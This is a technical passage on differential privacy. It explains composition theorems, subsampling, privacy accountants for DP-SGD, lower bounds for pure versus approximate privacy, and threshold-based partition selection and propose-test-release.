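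Steinke proves that basic composition is also exact for Laplace noise. The proof uses the same event as in the million-coordinate gradient, where every noise value shifts the privacy loss in the same direction. A developer who wants a total of ε = 1 over 10,000 steps must therefore run each step at ε₀ = 0.0001. For a single number with sensitivity 1, that means adding Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 14,000 at every step.

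### What usually happens

In an ordinary interview, the privacy losses mostly cancel. Each truthful answer adds 0.01 to the total and each lie subtracts 0.01. On average, the respondent tells the truth 5,025 times and lies 4,975 times, so the average total is 0.5. The standard deviation is 1, so the total lies between −1.5 and 2.5 in about 95% of interviews. An interviewer who accepts the more frequent answer is right about 69% of the time.

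The guarantee is also ε = 100 if the respondent answers only once and lies with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. That single answer gives her secret away, while the interviewer can only guess it from the 10,000 noisy answers. The pure guarantee is the same for both procedures because it depends only on the largest possible loss. To distinguish them, a guarantee must account for how likely each loss is, which δ makes possible.

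### Advanced composition

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010 that the total privacy loss over many training steps grows far more slowly if a small δ is allowed, a result known as the advanced composition theorem. Steinke's proof of a slightly sharper version has five steps.

1. Pure privacy keeps the loss Lᵢ of each step between −ε₀ and ε₀.
2. The average of e^(−Lᵢ) is exactly 1, because it adds up the probabilities of all outputs on the neighbouring dataset. A quantity that stays in this interval and has this property has a mean of at most ε₀²/2. At ε₀ = 0.01 the mean is at most 0.00005, which is 200 times smaller than the cap.
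3. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, then gives E[e^(tLᵢ)] ≤ exp(t(t+1)ε₀²/2) for every t > 0, where E denotes the average.
4. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the total loss L satisfies E[e^(tL)] ≤ exp(t(t+1)kε₀²/2). This holds even if later steps depend on earlier outputs, because the bound in step 3 applies whatever those outputs were.
5. By Markov's inequality, L exceeds ε with a probability of at most E[e^(tL)] · e^(−tε). Choosing the best t and setting the result equal to δ gives

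ε = kε₀²/2 + ε₀ · √(2k ln(1/δ)).

The first term is the average drift of the loss, and the second allows for its random fluctuation. For the 10,000 answers at δ = 10⁻⁵, the terms are 0.5 and 4.8, so ε is 5.3. The classic form, stated in *On Differentially Private Sampling from Gaussian and Product Distributions* (2023), has a drift term about twice as large, kε₀(e^(ε₀) − 1), and gives 5.8. Both values of ε are upper bounds. The total loss here is very close to a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and computing ε directly from that distribution gives about 4.4.

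The drop from 100 to about 5 does not require a generous δ. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the formula still gives only 22.

Basic composition sometimes gives a smaller total than advanced composition. With ε₀ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it is better for up to 23 steps, because the fluctuation term is large relative to the basic total when there are few steps. It is also better when ε₀ is large. At ε₀ = 2, the drift term alone equals the basic total. Private training has many steps, each with a small ε₀, and advanced composition is much better in that case. With a total of ε = 1 over 10,000 steps, it allows about 0.002 per step instead of 0.0001, so the Laplace noise can be 20 times smaller.

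Gaussian noise composes more simply, because its privacy loss is normally distributed and a sum of independent normal quantities is also normal. Without random sampling, k steps with noise multiplier σ therefore have the same guarantee as one step with σ/√k, so the noise per step has to grow only with √k to keep the guarantee fixed. If a developer instead describes each step by a pair (ε₀, δ₀), the δ₀ values add up. With 10,000 steps and a total δ of 10⁻⁵, each δ₀ must be below 10⁻⁹.

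### Random batches

DP-SGD's random batches also lower the cost of each step. Let q be the sampling rate, the probability that an example enters a given batch, and suppose that a step satisfies pure privacy with parameter ε for the batch it receives. Let D contain an example that D′ lacks. With probability 1 − q the batch leaves the example out, and the step behaves identically on both datasets. With probability q the batch includes it, and any event becomes at most e^ε times as likely. Altogether, the event is at most 1 − q + q·e^ε times as likely on D as on D′. A similar calculation bounds the opposite ratio, so the step satisfies pure privacy for the full dataset with

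ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

For a step with approximate privacy, ε changes in the same way and δ shrinks to qδ, an effect called amplification by subsampling. Steinke gives an algorithm for which the formula is exact, so no general improvement is possible. The definition of neighbouring datasets has to match the sampling method. The short argument above works for independent sampling with add-or-remove adjacency, and batches of a fixed size need replace-one adjacency. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) develops a general method that covers several sampling schemes and also proves lower bounds.

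With a sampling rate of q = 0.01, a step's ε falls from 1 to 0.017. When ε is small, sampling multiplies it by about q. When ε is large, sampling only subtracts about ln(1/q). A step with ε = 250, roughly the pure guarantee of a single LAP2 step on MNIST, would still have ε = 245 after sampling at 1%. Sampling is therefore most useful for steps that are already quite private, and a pure mechanism must add enormous noise to make a step with a large gradient that private.

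Under pure privacy, the per-step ε values still add linearly after sampling reduces them. For example, 10,000 steps with sampling rate q = 0.01 make 100 epochs, or passes through the data. If each step has ε = 1 for its batch, sampling reduces this to about 0.017, and the total is 10,000 × 0.017 ≈ 170. Steinke's example, run 10,000 times, reaches this total exactly, because an output that leaks the maximum at every step still has positive probability. For small ε, the total over T steps is about qTε, or ε for each of the qT batches that an example enters on average. Advanced composition on the same 10,000 steps gives a total of 9.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

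### The moments accountant

An analyst can combine Gaussian steps in the same way, by converting each step into an (ε, δ) pair, applying the sampling formula and then using advanced composition. Steinke points out that this bounds the tail of the privacy loss twice, once for each step and once for the whole run, and that each bound introduces a factor of about √ln(1/δ). Abadi and colleagues avoided the second bound with the moments accountant, which converts to (ε, δ) only once, at the end.

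1. **Bound the moments of one step.** For a positive number λ, define α(λ) as the logarithm of the average of e^(λL), where L is the privacy loss of the step, for the worst pair of neighbouring datasets. Clipping reduces that worst case to two one-dimensional distributions, measured in units of the clipping norm C. Without the example, the output is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With the example, the mean moves to 1 with probability q and stays at 0 otherwise. A program computes α(λ) by numerical integration. When q is small, α(λ) is approximately q²λ(λ+1)/(2σ²).
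2. **Add the moments over the steps.** For T identical steps the total is at most T·α(λ), for each λ separately. This is the same argument as step 4 of the composition proof.
3. **Convert to (ε, δ).** For a chosen δ, the run satisfies approximate privacy with ε equal to the smallest value of (T·α(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ over the available λ. Abadi and colleagues found that values of λ up to 32 were enough.

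"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" gives an example with sampling rate q = 0.01, noise multiplier σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps. The best moment order is λ = 19, at which each step adds about 0.00124 to the log moment, for a total of 12.4. Adding ln(1/δ) = 11.5 and dividing by 19 gives ε = 1.26 under the moments accountant. Advanced composition gives 9.34 for the same noise and number of steps. Running four times as many steps (400 epochs) raises ε to 2.55 with the moments accountant and 24.22 with advanced composition. The accountant's ε roughly doubles, as square-root growth predicts.

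The accountant gives a tighter bound without changing the training algorithm. A developer with a fixed privacy budget can therefore add less noise or train for more steps, and either usually makes the model more accurate.

### Rényi and numerical accountants

In 2017, Ilya Mironov turned the bound on moments into a privacy definition. Rényi differential privacy of order α requires the average of e^((α−1)L), where L is the privacy loss, to be at most e^((α−1)ε), so α equals λ + 1 in the moments accountant. At a fixed order, the ε values add across steps. As α tends to infinity, the average depends increasingly on the worst output, and the definition becomes pure differential privacy.

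Rényi accounting replaced the original moments accountant, and later work improved the final conversion to (ε, δ). Steinke's chapter includes a tighter formula that uses the exact definition of δ. This formula lowers ε in the published example from 1.26 to about 1.04.

Even so, moments are only a summary of the privacy loss, and converting them to (ε, δ) loses some precision. Numerical accountants keep the entire distribution. *Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (2025) sets out the procedure:

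1. Find a pair of distributions that is at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs of one step on any two neighbouring datasets.
2. Round the privacy loss for that pair to a grid of values.
3. Compute the distribution of the summed loss over all steps with the fast Fourier transform, an efficient algorithm for combining many distributions.
4. Read off δ for any ε as the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L)), where L is now the total loss.

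The accountant in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) rounds privacy losses up and treats the cut-off tail as infinite loss, so these approximations can only make the reported ε too high. In the published example, the summed loss is so close to normally distributed that a hand calculation gives nearly the exact ε, about 0.95. The table compares the four analyses of that run, all with the same noise and sampling.

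| Analysis of the same 10,000 steps | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| Advanced composition | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant, 2016 | 1.26 |
| Rényi moments with the sharper conversion | 1.04 |
| Full distribution of the privacy loss | 0.95 |

Most of the gain came in 2016, but the later improvements still matter in practice. *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022) compared Rényi and numerical accounting on Criteo, a dataset of advertising clicks, using the same model and hyperparameters. With numerical accounting, training needed less noise for the same ε, and the models improved at every privacy level, most of all at small ε.

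Rényi accounting remains useful for newer training schemes. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) studies methods that can correlate noise across steps. Its Rényi accountant closely matched a simulation-based reference for ε above roughly 2 to 4, but a different accountant gave tighter bounds for ε of 1 or less.

Rényi accounting can give a smaller ε than numerical methods that lose no information. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) shows this for fixed-size batches under replace-one adjacency, in various training settings though not all. A numerical accountant needs one pair of distributions that is the worst case for every ε at once, and here it has to combine two candidates to get one. A Rényi accountant needs a worst case for only one order at a time, so it can use a less pessimistic pair.

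None of these tools lowers the total ε under pure differential privacy. If each of k steps satisfies pure ε₀-differential privacy and the worst-case outputs of all the steps can occur in the same run, an exact accountant set to δ = 0 gives a total of kε₀, the same as basic composition.

### How DP-SGD became the standard

Shokri and Shmatikov's *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2015), an early attempt at private deep learning, used pure differential privacy. Its method was designed to let organisations such as hospitals train a network together without pooling their records. Each participant trained on its own data for an epoch, then uploaded some of the resulting parameter changes to a shared server with Laplace noise added. The participant first clipped each change to between −γ and γ, so one record could alter it by at most 2γ.

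The system divided a participant's budget for an epoch equally among the c values that the participant could upload. Shokri and Shmatikov plotted accuracy against the budget per value, ε/c, from 0.001 to 100. The total ε for the participant's data is the sum over all uploaded values, so a budget per value that looks strict on that scale can give a weak guarantee. Their convolutional network for MNIST had 105,506 parameters. At a budget of 1 per value, one epoch used ε = 105,506 if the participant shared every change, and about 1,055 if the participant shared 1% of them. Each further epoch added the same amount. Abadi and colleagues wrote that the total per participant on MNIST "exceeds several thousand".

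Even these budgets required heavy noise. The system spent eight ninths of each value's budget on deciding whether to upload it, so at a budget of 1 per value, the Laplace noise on an uploaded value had a scale of 18γ, or 18 times the largest change that clipping allowed. Shokri and Shmatikov found that accuracy fell as the budget shrank, but joint training still beat training alone when many participants shared a large fraction of their changes.

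Part of the huge total came from how the privacy loss was added up. At a budget of 0.01 per value with every change shared, basic composition gives ε = 1,055 for an epoch, while advanced composition gives about 21 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Allowing this small δ would therefore have cut the reported ε by a factor of 50 without changing the system. It would have helped much less at a budget of 1 per value, where advanced composition still gives about 54,000.

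A year later, Abadi and colleagues reported single-digit values of ε for the whole training run, covering all parameters and all steps. At δ = 10⁻⁵, their MNIST network reached 90% accuracy with ε = 0.5, 95% with ε = 2 and 97% with ε = 8, against 98.3% without privacy. On CIFAR-10 they reached 73% with ε = 8, against about 80% for a non-private baseline. Both CIFAR-10 models used layers pretrained on a public dataset.

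The two systems differed in more than δ, so comparing their results does not isolate its effect. Abadi and colleagues had all 60,000 MNIST training images in one place, whereas each participant in the earlier system held 600. They also clipped the gradient as a single vector in the ℓ2 norm, instead of clipping each value separately. However, that clipping is efficient only with noise suited to the ℓ2 norm, and the moments accountant's bound can give useful totals only when δ is above zero. These choices support one another, which helps explain why later work adopted them together.

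Software libraries then made these methods easy to use. Posit's *What could be treacherous about summary statistics?* describes how TensorFlow Privacy, a library for Google's TensorFlow, wraps ordinary optimisers so that they clip gradients and add noise, and also supplies privacy accounting. Opacus does the same for PyTorch, and JAX-Privacy does it for JAX. According to Bok, Opacus and JAX-Privacy both include Rényi and numerical accountants, and DP-SGD is now the de facto standard for private optimisation.

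Developers often choose a privacy target first and then calculate how much noise it requires. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, for example, fixes δ, the sampling rate, the number of rounds and a target ε, then searches for the smallest noise multiplier that meets the target. This procedure gives an approximate guarantee by default. If δ were zero, no noise multiplier would meet the target, so a pure guarantee would require both a different mechanism and a different accountant.

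## Lower bounds on what any pure private algorithm can achieve

The pure mechanisms described so far need more noise as the numbers of parameters and training steps grow, but an algorithm that does something other than add noise to a true answer might avoid this problem. Lower bounds can show whether the problem comes from these mechanisms or from the definition of pure differential privacy, because they give the minimum number of records that any algorithm with a given guarantee needs to be accurate. For estimating a mean and for minimising a convex loss, they show that the problem comes from the definition.

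### The packing argument

The standard proof of lower bounds for pure privacy is the packing argument, which goes back to Hardt and Talwar's *On the Geometry of Differential Privacy* (2009). Its simplest form, with replace-one adjacency, has four steps.

1. Choose K datasets D₁, …, D_K with n records each. Let Gᵢ be the set of outputs that count as correct for Dᵢ, and choose the datasets so that no output is correct for two of them.
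2. Suppose that an algorithm M satisfies pure ε-DP and is accurate, so that Pr[M(Dᵢ) ∈ Gᵢ] ≥ 1/2 for every i.
3. D₁ differs from any other Dᵢ in at most n records. By group privacy, Pr[M(D₁) ∈ Gᵢ] ≥ e^(−εn) · Pr[M(Dᵢ) ∈ Gᵢ] ≥ ½ · e^(−εn).
4. The sets Gᵢ do not overlap, so their probabilities under D₁ add up to at most 1. Hence K · ½ · e^(−εn) ≤ 1, which rearranges to

n ≥ ln(K/2)/ε.

When M runs on D₁, it must give a small probability to every answer that would be right on some other dataset. If there are too many such answers, these probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible. The only way to lower each wrong answer's required probability is to add records.

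The bound depends on the logarithm of K, so it stays small even when K is fairly large. Suppose all patients in a dataset have the same diagnosis, and the algorithm has to name it from a list of a million codes. At ε = 1 the bound is only 14 patients. It becomes severe when K grows exponentially with the dimension of the answer, since ln K is then proportional to the dimension.

Hardt and Talwar applied the argument to d linear queries, such as counts of how many patients have each of d conditions. They showed that any pure algorithm has an error of at least order d/ε per count if the conditions can occur in any combination. Independent Laplace noise already achieves this, so no pure method can improve on it by more than a constant factor for the hospital that publishes the prevalence of 500 conditions. De (2011) simplified the proof and extended it to nonlinear queries in *Lower bounds in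 differential privacy*.

The bound still holds if the algorithm only has to be accurate on random samples, rather than on the often artificial datasets in a packing. *Private Hypothesis Selection* (2019) replaces the K datasets with K well-separated probability distributions and requires the algorithm to identify which one generated a sample of n records. Any two such samples differ in at most n records, so step 3 still applies and n must again be at least of order (log K)/ε.

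### Where the proof breaks when δ is above zero

Under approximate privacy, group privacy has the extra δ term, and step 3 becomes

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ Gᵢ] ≥ ½ · e^(−εn) − δ/(e^ε − 1).

The first term shrinks as n grows but the second stays fixed, so at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the right-hand side is already negative at n = 12. From that point, M may give every wrong answer a probability of zero, which leaves no positive lower bounds to sum in step 4. In *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, Bun and Steinke (2016) place this breakdown at groups of about log(1/δ)/ε records.

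A packing argument therefore cannot prove that an approximate algorithm needs more than about log(1/δ)/ε records, however large K is. With K = 2^(500,000) and ε = 1, the pure bound is about 347,000 records, while the approximate bound is at most about 12. Even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the approximate bound is at most about 230.

To show that approximate algorithms need fewer records, a researcher has to find one that needs fewer than the pure lower bound. The failure of one proof in the approximate case is not enough. Adding Gaussian noise achieves this for the mean of high-dimensional records.

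### Estimating a mean

Suppose each record has d entries, each +1 or −1, such as a patient's answers to d yes-or-no questions. The algorithm must release the average of every column with an average error of at most α.

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) give the full packing in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*. An error-correcting code supplies K = 2^(d/2) possible records, any two of which differ in at least 1/256 of their entries. Each dataset consists of n copies of one of these records, so the means of any two datasets are too far apart for one answer to be within a small constant error of both. Since ln K is about 0.35 · d, a pure private algorithm needs on the order of d/ε records to achieve that error.

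Padding the datasets makes the bound depend on the accuracy α. Only d/(20ε) records carry the copies. Half of the rest equal a fixed record c and half equal −c, so they cancel in the mean. Two datasets now differ in only d/(20ε) records, however large n is, but their means lie closer together as n grows. An algorithm with more records must therefore still have some error, and the number of records required for accuracy α rises to order d/(αε).

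The factor 1/α depends on this construction. *Private Hypothesis Selection* points out that a general lemma with this factor would contradict known algorithms. One way to obtain the factor is to choose distributions that all lie close to one central distribution, as *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) does with a packing around the uniform distribution.

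Approximate privacy requires on the order of √(d log(1/δ))/(αε) records, and Gaussian noise achieves this. For d = 1,000,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, ignoring constants, the pure formula gives 10 million records, while the approximate formula gives about 34,000 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The approximate figure rises slowly as δ falls, as the table shows.

| δ | Records, constants dropped |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 34,000 |
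| 10⁻¹⁰ | 48,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 152,000 |
| 10^(−10,000) | 1.5 million |
| 0 (pure privacy) | 10 million |

The two formulas agree only when log(1/δ) reaches order d, which here means a δ of about 10^(−434,000). De proves a similar gap between pure and approximate privacy for a specially constructed class of queries, and the gap persists even when δ is almost exponentially small in the number of records. When d is small, as with the hospital's counts, pure privacy does no worse than approximate privacy.

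Constants matter here because the pure formula might overstate how many records a clever algorithm needs. With constants included, Laplace noise requires about 20 million records in the example and Gaussian noise about 60,000. A second proof of the pure bound, from Steinke and Ullman's *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015), can show that no pure algorithm needs as few records as Gaussian noise.

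Suppose a dataset consists of n copies of a random record x. The score of the released mean is the sum of the products of its entries with the matching entries of x, so a perfect answer scores d. If the average error is 0.1, the score is at least 0.8 · d in at least half of all runs. A mean computed from copies of an unrelated random record reaches that score with probability at most e^(−0.32d). Under pure privacy, changing all n records can raise a probability by a factor of at most e^(εn), so εn must be at least about 0.32 · d. In the example, that is 320,000 records, more than five times what Gaussian noise needs. The best possible pure algorithm therefore needs between 320,000 and 20 million records.

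### Fingerprinting codes

Without privacy, about log d random records are enough to estimate the averages of d attributes in a population to a fixed accuracy. For a million attributes, that is only a few dozen records. Until 2013, the best lower bound for approximate privacy was also of order log d, so with a small δ, privacy might have required almost no extra records. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) ruled that out using fingerprinting codes, a tool from copyright protection.

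A publisher can hide a different string of bits, or codeword, in each customer's copy of a film. Several customers may combine their copies to make a pirated one. They can alter a hidden bit only where their copies differ, so if all their codewords have a 1 in some position, the pirated copy has a 1 there too. A fingerprinting code is a set of codewords with a tracing procedure that lets the publisher identify at least one of these customers from the pirated copy.

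Bun and colleagues turn this into an attack on private averages:

1. Make each person's record a codeword of length d.
2. Run the algorithm to get approximate column averages, and round each one to 0 or 1.
3. If every record has a 1 in a column, an accurate average there is close to 1 and rounds to 1. The same holds for 0, so the rounded string obeys the rule for pirated copies.
4. Apply the tracing procedure, which names at least one person in the dataset.

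Since there are n people, the procedure must name some particular person with probability at least about 1/n. The code guarantees that this probability falls almost to zero if that person's record is replaced. Approximate privacy does not allow such a drop when δ is much smaller than 1/n, so an accurate algorithm cannot be private.

With the best codes, the attack works once the codewords have length about n². An accurate private algorithm therefore needs at least about √d records, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike packing, this proof changes only one record at a time, so it still works when group privacy breaks down.

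### From approximate to pure privacy

The lower bound of Bun and colleagues does not grow as δ shrinks, although the lower bound for pure differential privacy is far larger. Steinke and Ullman connected the two bounds by adding a limited amount of group privacy to the fingerprinting attack.

The proof starts with an accurate algorithm M that takes n records and satisfies approximate privacy with ε = 1, and uses it to build an algorithm for n/k records. The new algorithm copies each record k times and runs M on the result. Changing one record of the smaller dataset changes k records of M's input, so the new algorithm has a guarantee of ε = k, with δ multiplied by about e^k. This guarantee still contradicts the tracing attack as long as k is at most of order log(1/δ).

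The attack therefore applies to a dataset of only n/k people. It succeeds if d is at least of order (n/k)² · log(1/δ), where the logarithm makes false accusations rare enough. The attack must fail against an accurate private algorithm, so d must be smaller than this. Setting k to about log(1/δ) then requires n to be at least of order √(d log(1/δ)), and the padding method multiplies this bound by 1/(αε). A smaller δ allows more copies, which strengthens the bound.

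The theorem requires δ to be smaller than 1/n by a factor that grows with n. In the worked example, δ = 10⁻⁵ is only about a third of 1/34,000, so 34,000 indicates the scale of the requirement but is not a proved minimum.

Bun and Steinke use a packing argument to derive the √d dependence for Gaussian noise. They define ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy, which requires the moments of the privacy loss to be no larger than those of a Gaussian mechanism with ρ = Δ₂²/(2σ²). Under this guarantee, an output can reveal at most ρn² nats of information about a dataset of n records. An accurate output must identify one of K datasets, which takes about ln K nats, so n must be at least of order √(ln K/ρ). For the mean, ln K is proportional to d, so this bound grows with √d.

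Zero-concentrated differential privacy, which Gaussian noise satisfies, can reduce the number of records needed to answer statistical queries only to about its square root. If an algorithm satisfies this definition with ρ = α² and answers a set of queries on n records with error α, then a pure algorithm with ε = α can answer the same queries from 5n² records with at most ten times the error. For column averages, the square is necessary, up to constants. Algorithms that reduce the number of records further have to use δ in a way that Gaussian noise does not.

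The accuracy gap between pure and approximate privacy exists only when a trusted party holds the raw records. In the local model, each person randomises their own data before sending it, as in the survey with two coins. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) proves that approximate privacy is no more accurate than pure privacy in that model. Pure local algorithms also protect groups unusually well, because ε grows only by a factor of about √k for a group of k people.

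### Minimising a convex loss

Training a model means finding parameters θ that make the average loss over the records small, a task known as empirical risk minimisation. Bassily and colleagues studied it for convex losses, the class that includes logistic regression and support vector machines. They assume that θ lies in a convex set of diameter 1 and that one record's loss changes by at most the distance that θ moves. They measure the excess risk, how far the average loss over n records at the private θ lies above its lowest possible value. The best achievable rates are as follows, with constants dropped.

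| Loss | Pure privacy | Approximate privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | d/(nε) | √(d log(1/δ))/(nε) |
| Strongly convex, up to logarithms | d²/(n²ε²) | d/(n²ε²) |

With a million parameters, a million records and ε = 1, the excess risk rate for convex losses is 1 under pure privacy and about 0.004 under approximate privacy with δ = 10⁻⁷. No choice of parameters can have an excess risk above 1 in this setting, so the pure guarantee is no better than ignoring the data.

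The lower bounds follow from the lower bounds for estimating the mean. Let each record be a vector x of length 1, let its loss be −⟨θ, x⟩, and let θ range over the unit ball. The best θ then points in the direction of the average record. An algorithm that nearly minimizes the loss therefore releases a good estimate of that direction, so the packing and fingerprinting arguments apply to it. Because this loss is linear, restricting the problem to smoother or simpler losses does not avoid the bound.

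The 2014 lower bound for approximate privacy lacked a factor of √log(1/δ). In *Lower Bounds for Differentially Private ERM*, Liu and Lu (2021) credit Steinke and Ullman with adding this factor, and two later teams, in 2017 and 2019, with algorithms that match the improved bound.

Bassily and colleagues reached the two rates with different algorithms. Noisy gradient descent comes within logarithmic factors of the approximate rate, using n² steps that each process one randomly chosen record. They knew of no way to make it optimal under pure privacy, because it appears to need advanced composition to run for enough steps. For the pure rate they used the exponential mechanism, which samples θ with a probability that falls exponentially with its loss. Even the best pure algorithm therefore has an excess risk about √(d/log(1/δ)) times as large as under approximate privacy, or roughly 250 times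 in the example above.

### How far the bounds apply to neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex, but this does not make the general problem easier, because a method that handles losses in general must also handle convex ones. *Differentially Private Non-Convex Optimization under the KL Condition with Optimal Rates* (2023) extends the 2014 lower bound to losses that must rise at a minimum rate away from their lowest point. Liu and Lu extend the bounds to problems with no limit on θ by continuing the loss outside the bounded set so that moving θ back into the set never increases the loss.

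These theorems prove that every private algorithm is inaccurate on some dataset and loss, but not that this happens when a particular network is trained on ordinary photographs or text. A pure algorithm has to protect privacy on every dataset, but a developer needs it to be accurate only on realistic ones.

The bound from the packing argument depends on the number of incompatible answers, and a network's parameter count can be a poor guide to that number. Many parameter settings of a large network make the same predictions, so the sets of correct outputs for different datasets may overlap. For example, suppose a linear classifier separates two classes and every point lies at least a distance γ from the boundary. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2021) report in *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* that about 1/γ² examples are then enough under either pure or approximate privacy, whatever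 the dimension d. If the classifier must also withstand small changes to its inputs, far fewer answers are correct for any one dataset, and pure privacy requires a number of examples of order d/ε.

The structure of the problem can also lower the error. *Private Empirical Risk Minimization Beyond the Worst Case* (Talwar, Thakurta and Zhang, 2014) shows that the error can depend on the shape of the set of allowed parameters instead of on √d. For linear models with no limit on θ, Liu and Lu cite a rate of order √rank/(nε) under approximate privacy, where the rank is that of the feature matrix, because noise in directions the features never use does not change the loss. This improvement disappears when θ must stay inside a bounded set, and it does not extend to convex losses in general.

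If a network's gradients stay near a subspace of r dimensions, Gaussian noise may have the same advantage, because the amount of noise inside the subspace does not depend on d. The Cod-RNA experiment showed that spherical noise lacks this advantage.

Low rank alone does not invalidate the packing argument either. Each dataset in the simplest packing consists of n copies of one record, so its records lie on a single line. The packing is large because that line can point in exponentially many directions, and the algorithm is not given the direction in advance.

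A subspace chosen without the private data does help a pure algorithm, because the packing then has to fit inside it. Liu and Lu mention work from 2020 that finds such a subspace with public data. If the subspace has 100 dimensions and contains a good solution, the convex rates depend on 100 instead of d, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ the gap between pure and approximate privacy shrinks to a factor of about 3. The factor is about 9 with 1,000 dimensions and about 295 with a million.

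## Methods that work only if delta is above zero

The tasks described so far can be done under pure privacy with more records. Some useful methods, however, violate pure privacy no matter how many records they have, because the data determine which outputs are possible. Under pure privacy, an output that is impossible on one dataset must be impossible on all its neighbours and so, by group privacy, on every dataset. With δ above zero, some outputs may be possible on one dataset and impossible on its neighbour, as long as their total probability is at most δ.

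### Publishing words from an unknown vocabulary

Suppose a company wants to publish the words that people type on its phone keyboard, and each user contributes one word. Nobody can list the vocabulary in advance, because people type new slang, surnames and passwords. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) defines the general task as publishing as many of the words in the data as possible, and no others, when the words come from an unknown and possibly infinite set.

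Under pure differential privacy, an algorithm that never publishes a word nobody typed cannot publish any words at all. Let p(n) be the probability that it publishes a particular word that n users typed, so p(0) = 0. Adding one user can multiply this probability by at most e^ε, so p(1) is at most e^ε · 0 = 0. By the same argument, p(2) = 0, and so on for any number of users.

If the company can write down a finite list of possible words, it can achieve pure privacy by adding Laplace noise to every count on the list, including the zeros. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) studies this setting. The company will sometimes publish words that nobody typed. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, and at ε = 1 the noise on the zero counts exceeds 12 for more than 400 million of them. To publish only about one false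 word on average, the company would have to ignore every noisy count below 32. If words can have any length, there are infinitely many zero counts and no threshold is high enough.

Approximate privacy allows a simpler method that looks only at words in the data:

1. Count how many users typed each word that occurs.
2. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each of these counts.
3. Publish the words whose noisy count exceeds a threshold T, along with the noisy counts if they are useful.

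Korolova, Kenthapadi and colleagues developed the threshold method for search logs in *Releasing Search Queries and Clicks Privately*, after AOL had published its users' searches without adequate protection. *A Unifying Privacy Analysis Framework for Unknown Domain Algorithms in Differential Privacy* (Rogers, 2023) gives the threshold as T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, T is 11.82, so a word usually needs about 12 users to appear.

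T is set so that a word typed by only one user is published with probability δ. Suppose Ana is the only user who typed her surname, and let D include her record and D′ leave it out. On D′ the surname is not among the counts, so the algorithm cannot publish it. On D its count is 1, and the algorithm publishes it only if the noise exceeds T − 1 = 10.82. Laplace noise of scale 1 exceeds 10.82 with probability ½ · e^(−10.82) = 10⁻⁵, which is δ.

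If the algorithm publishes Ana's surname, the privacy loss is infinite, because that output is possible only on D. If it withholds the surname, the rest of the output is almost equally likely on both datasets. If Ana had typed a common word instead, both datasets would have a count for that word. The two counts would differ by 1, and the Laplace noise would keep the loss within ε. So δ covers only the event that the algorithm publishes a word that only one person typed.

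*Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) uses this split to compute tighter totals. It treats a threshold method with Gaussian noise as an ordinary Gaussian mechanism plus a separate coin that can land heads only if the person's record is present. An accountant can then combine the Gaussian part with the other steps of a pipeline without loss.

The threshold method is close to the best possible. The best rule starts from p(0) = 0 and raises each p(n) as far as the definition allows, given p(n − 1). Harrison and Manurangsi (2026), in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, credit earlier work with proving this rule optimal when each user contributes one word, and extend it to Rényi privacy. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best rule publishes a word with 12 users 76% of the time, compared with 58% for Laplace noise with a threshold. Part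 of the gap arises because the Laplace method also gives a noisy count. Harrison and Manurangsi also prove that, for some privacy settings, no single method is best on every dataset when users contribute several words each.

A developer could use the same method to choose a tokenizer's vocabulary from private text, and the tokenizer would also be private because post-processing preserves differential privacy.

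### Testing whether an answer is stable

Sensitivity is a worst case over all datasets, and the actual dataset may be far from it. The median of a set of salaries, for example, usually barely moves when one person leaves. Noise scaled to the largest change that one record could make to the result on this particular dataset would often be smaller, but the size of the noise can then reveal a record.

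Dwork and Roth show this with values that are all either 0 or 1,000,000. In a dataset of 51 zeros and 50 millions, the median is 0 and no single change can move it, so the algorithm would add no noise. If one person with a zero is removed, the median is still 0 (taking the smaller value in a tie), but adding one more million would move it to 1,000,000, so the algorithm would add enormous noise. An answer of exactly 0 would therefore reveal that this person is in the data.

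Propose-test-release, a method due to Dwork and Lei, avoids this problem by testing first:

1. **Propose** a bound b on how much one record can change the answer.
2. **Test** how many records would have to change to reach a dataset where the bound fails. Changing one record alters this distance by at most 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε protects it.
3. **Release** the answer with noise scaled to b if the noisy distance exceeds a threshold. Otherwise output "no answer".

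When b = 0, the algorithm releases the answer with no noise. The distance in step 2 is then the distance to instability, which is the number of records that would have to be added or removed to reach a dataset where one further change could alter the answer. The usual threshold is ln(1/δ)/ε, which is 11.5 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

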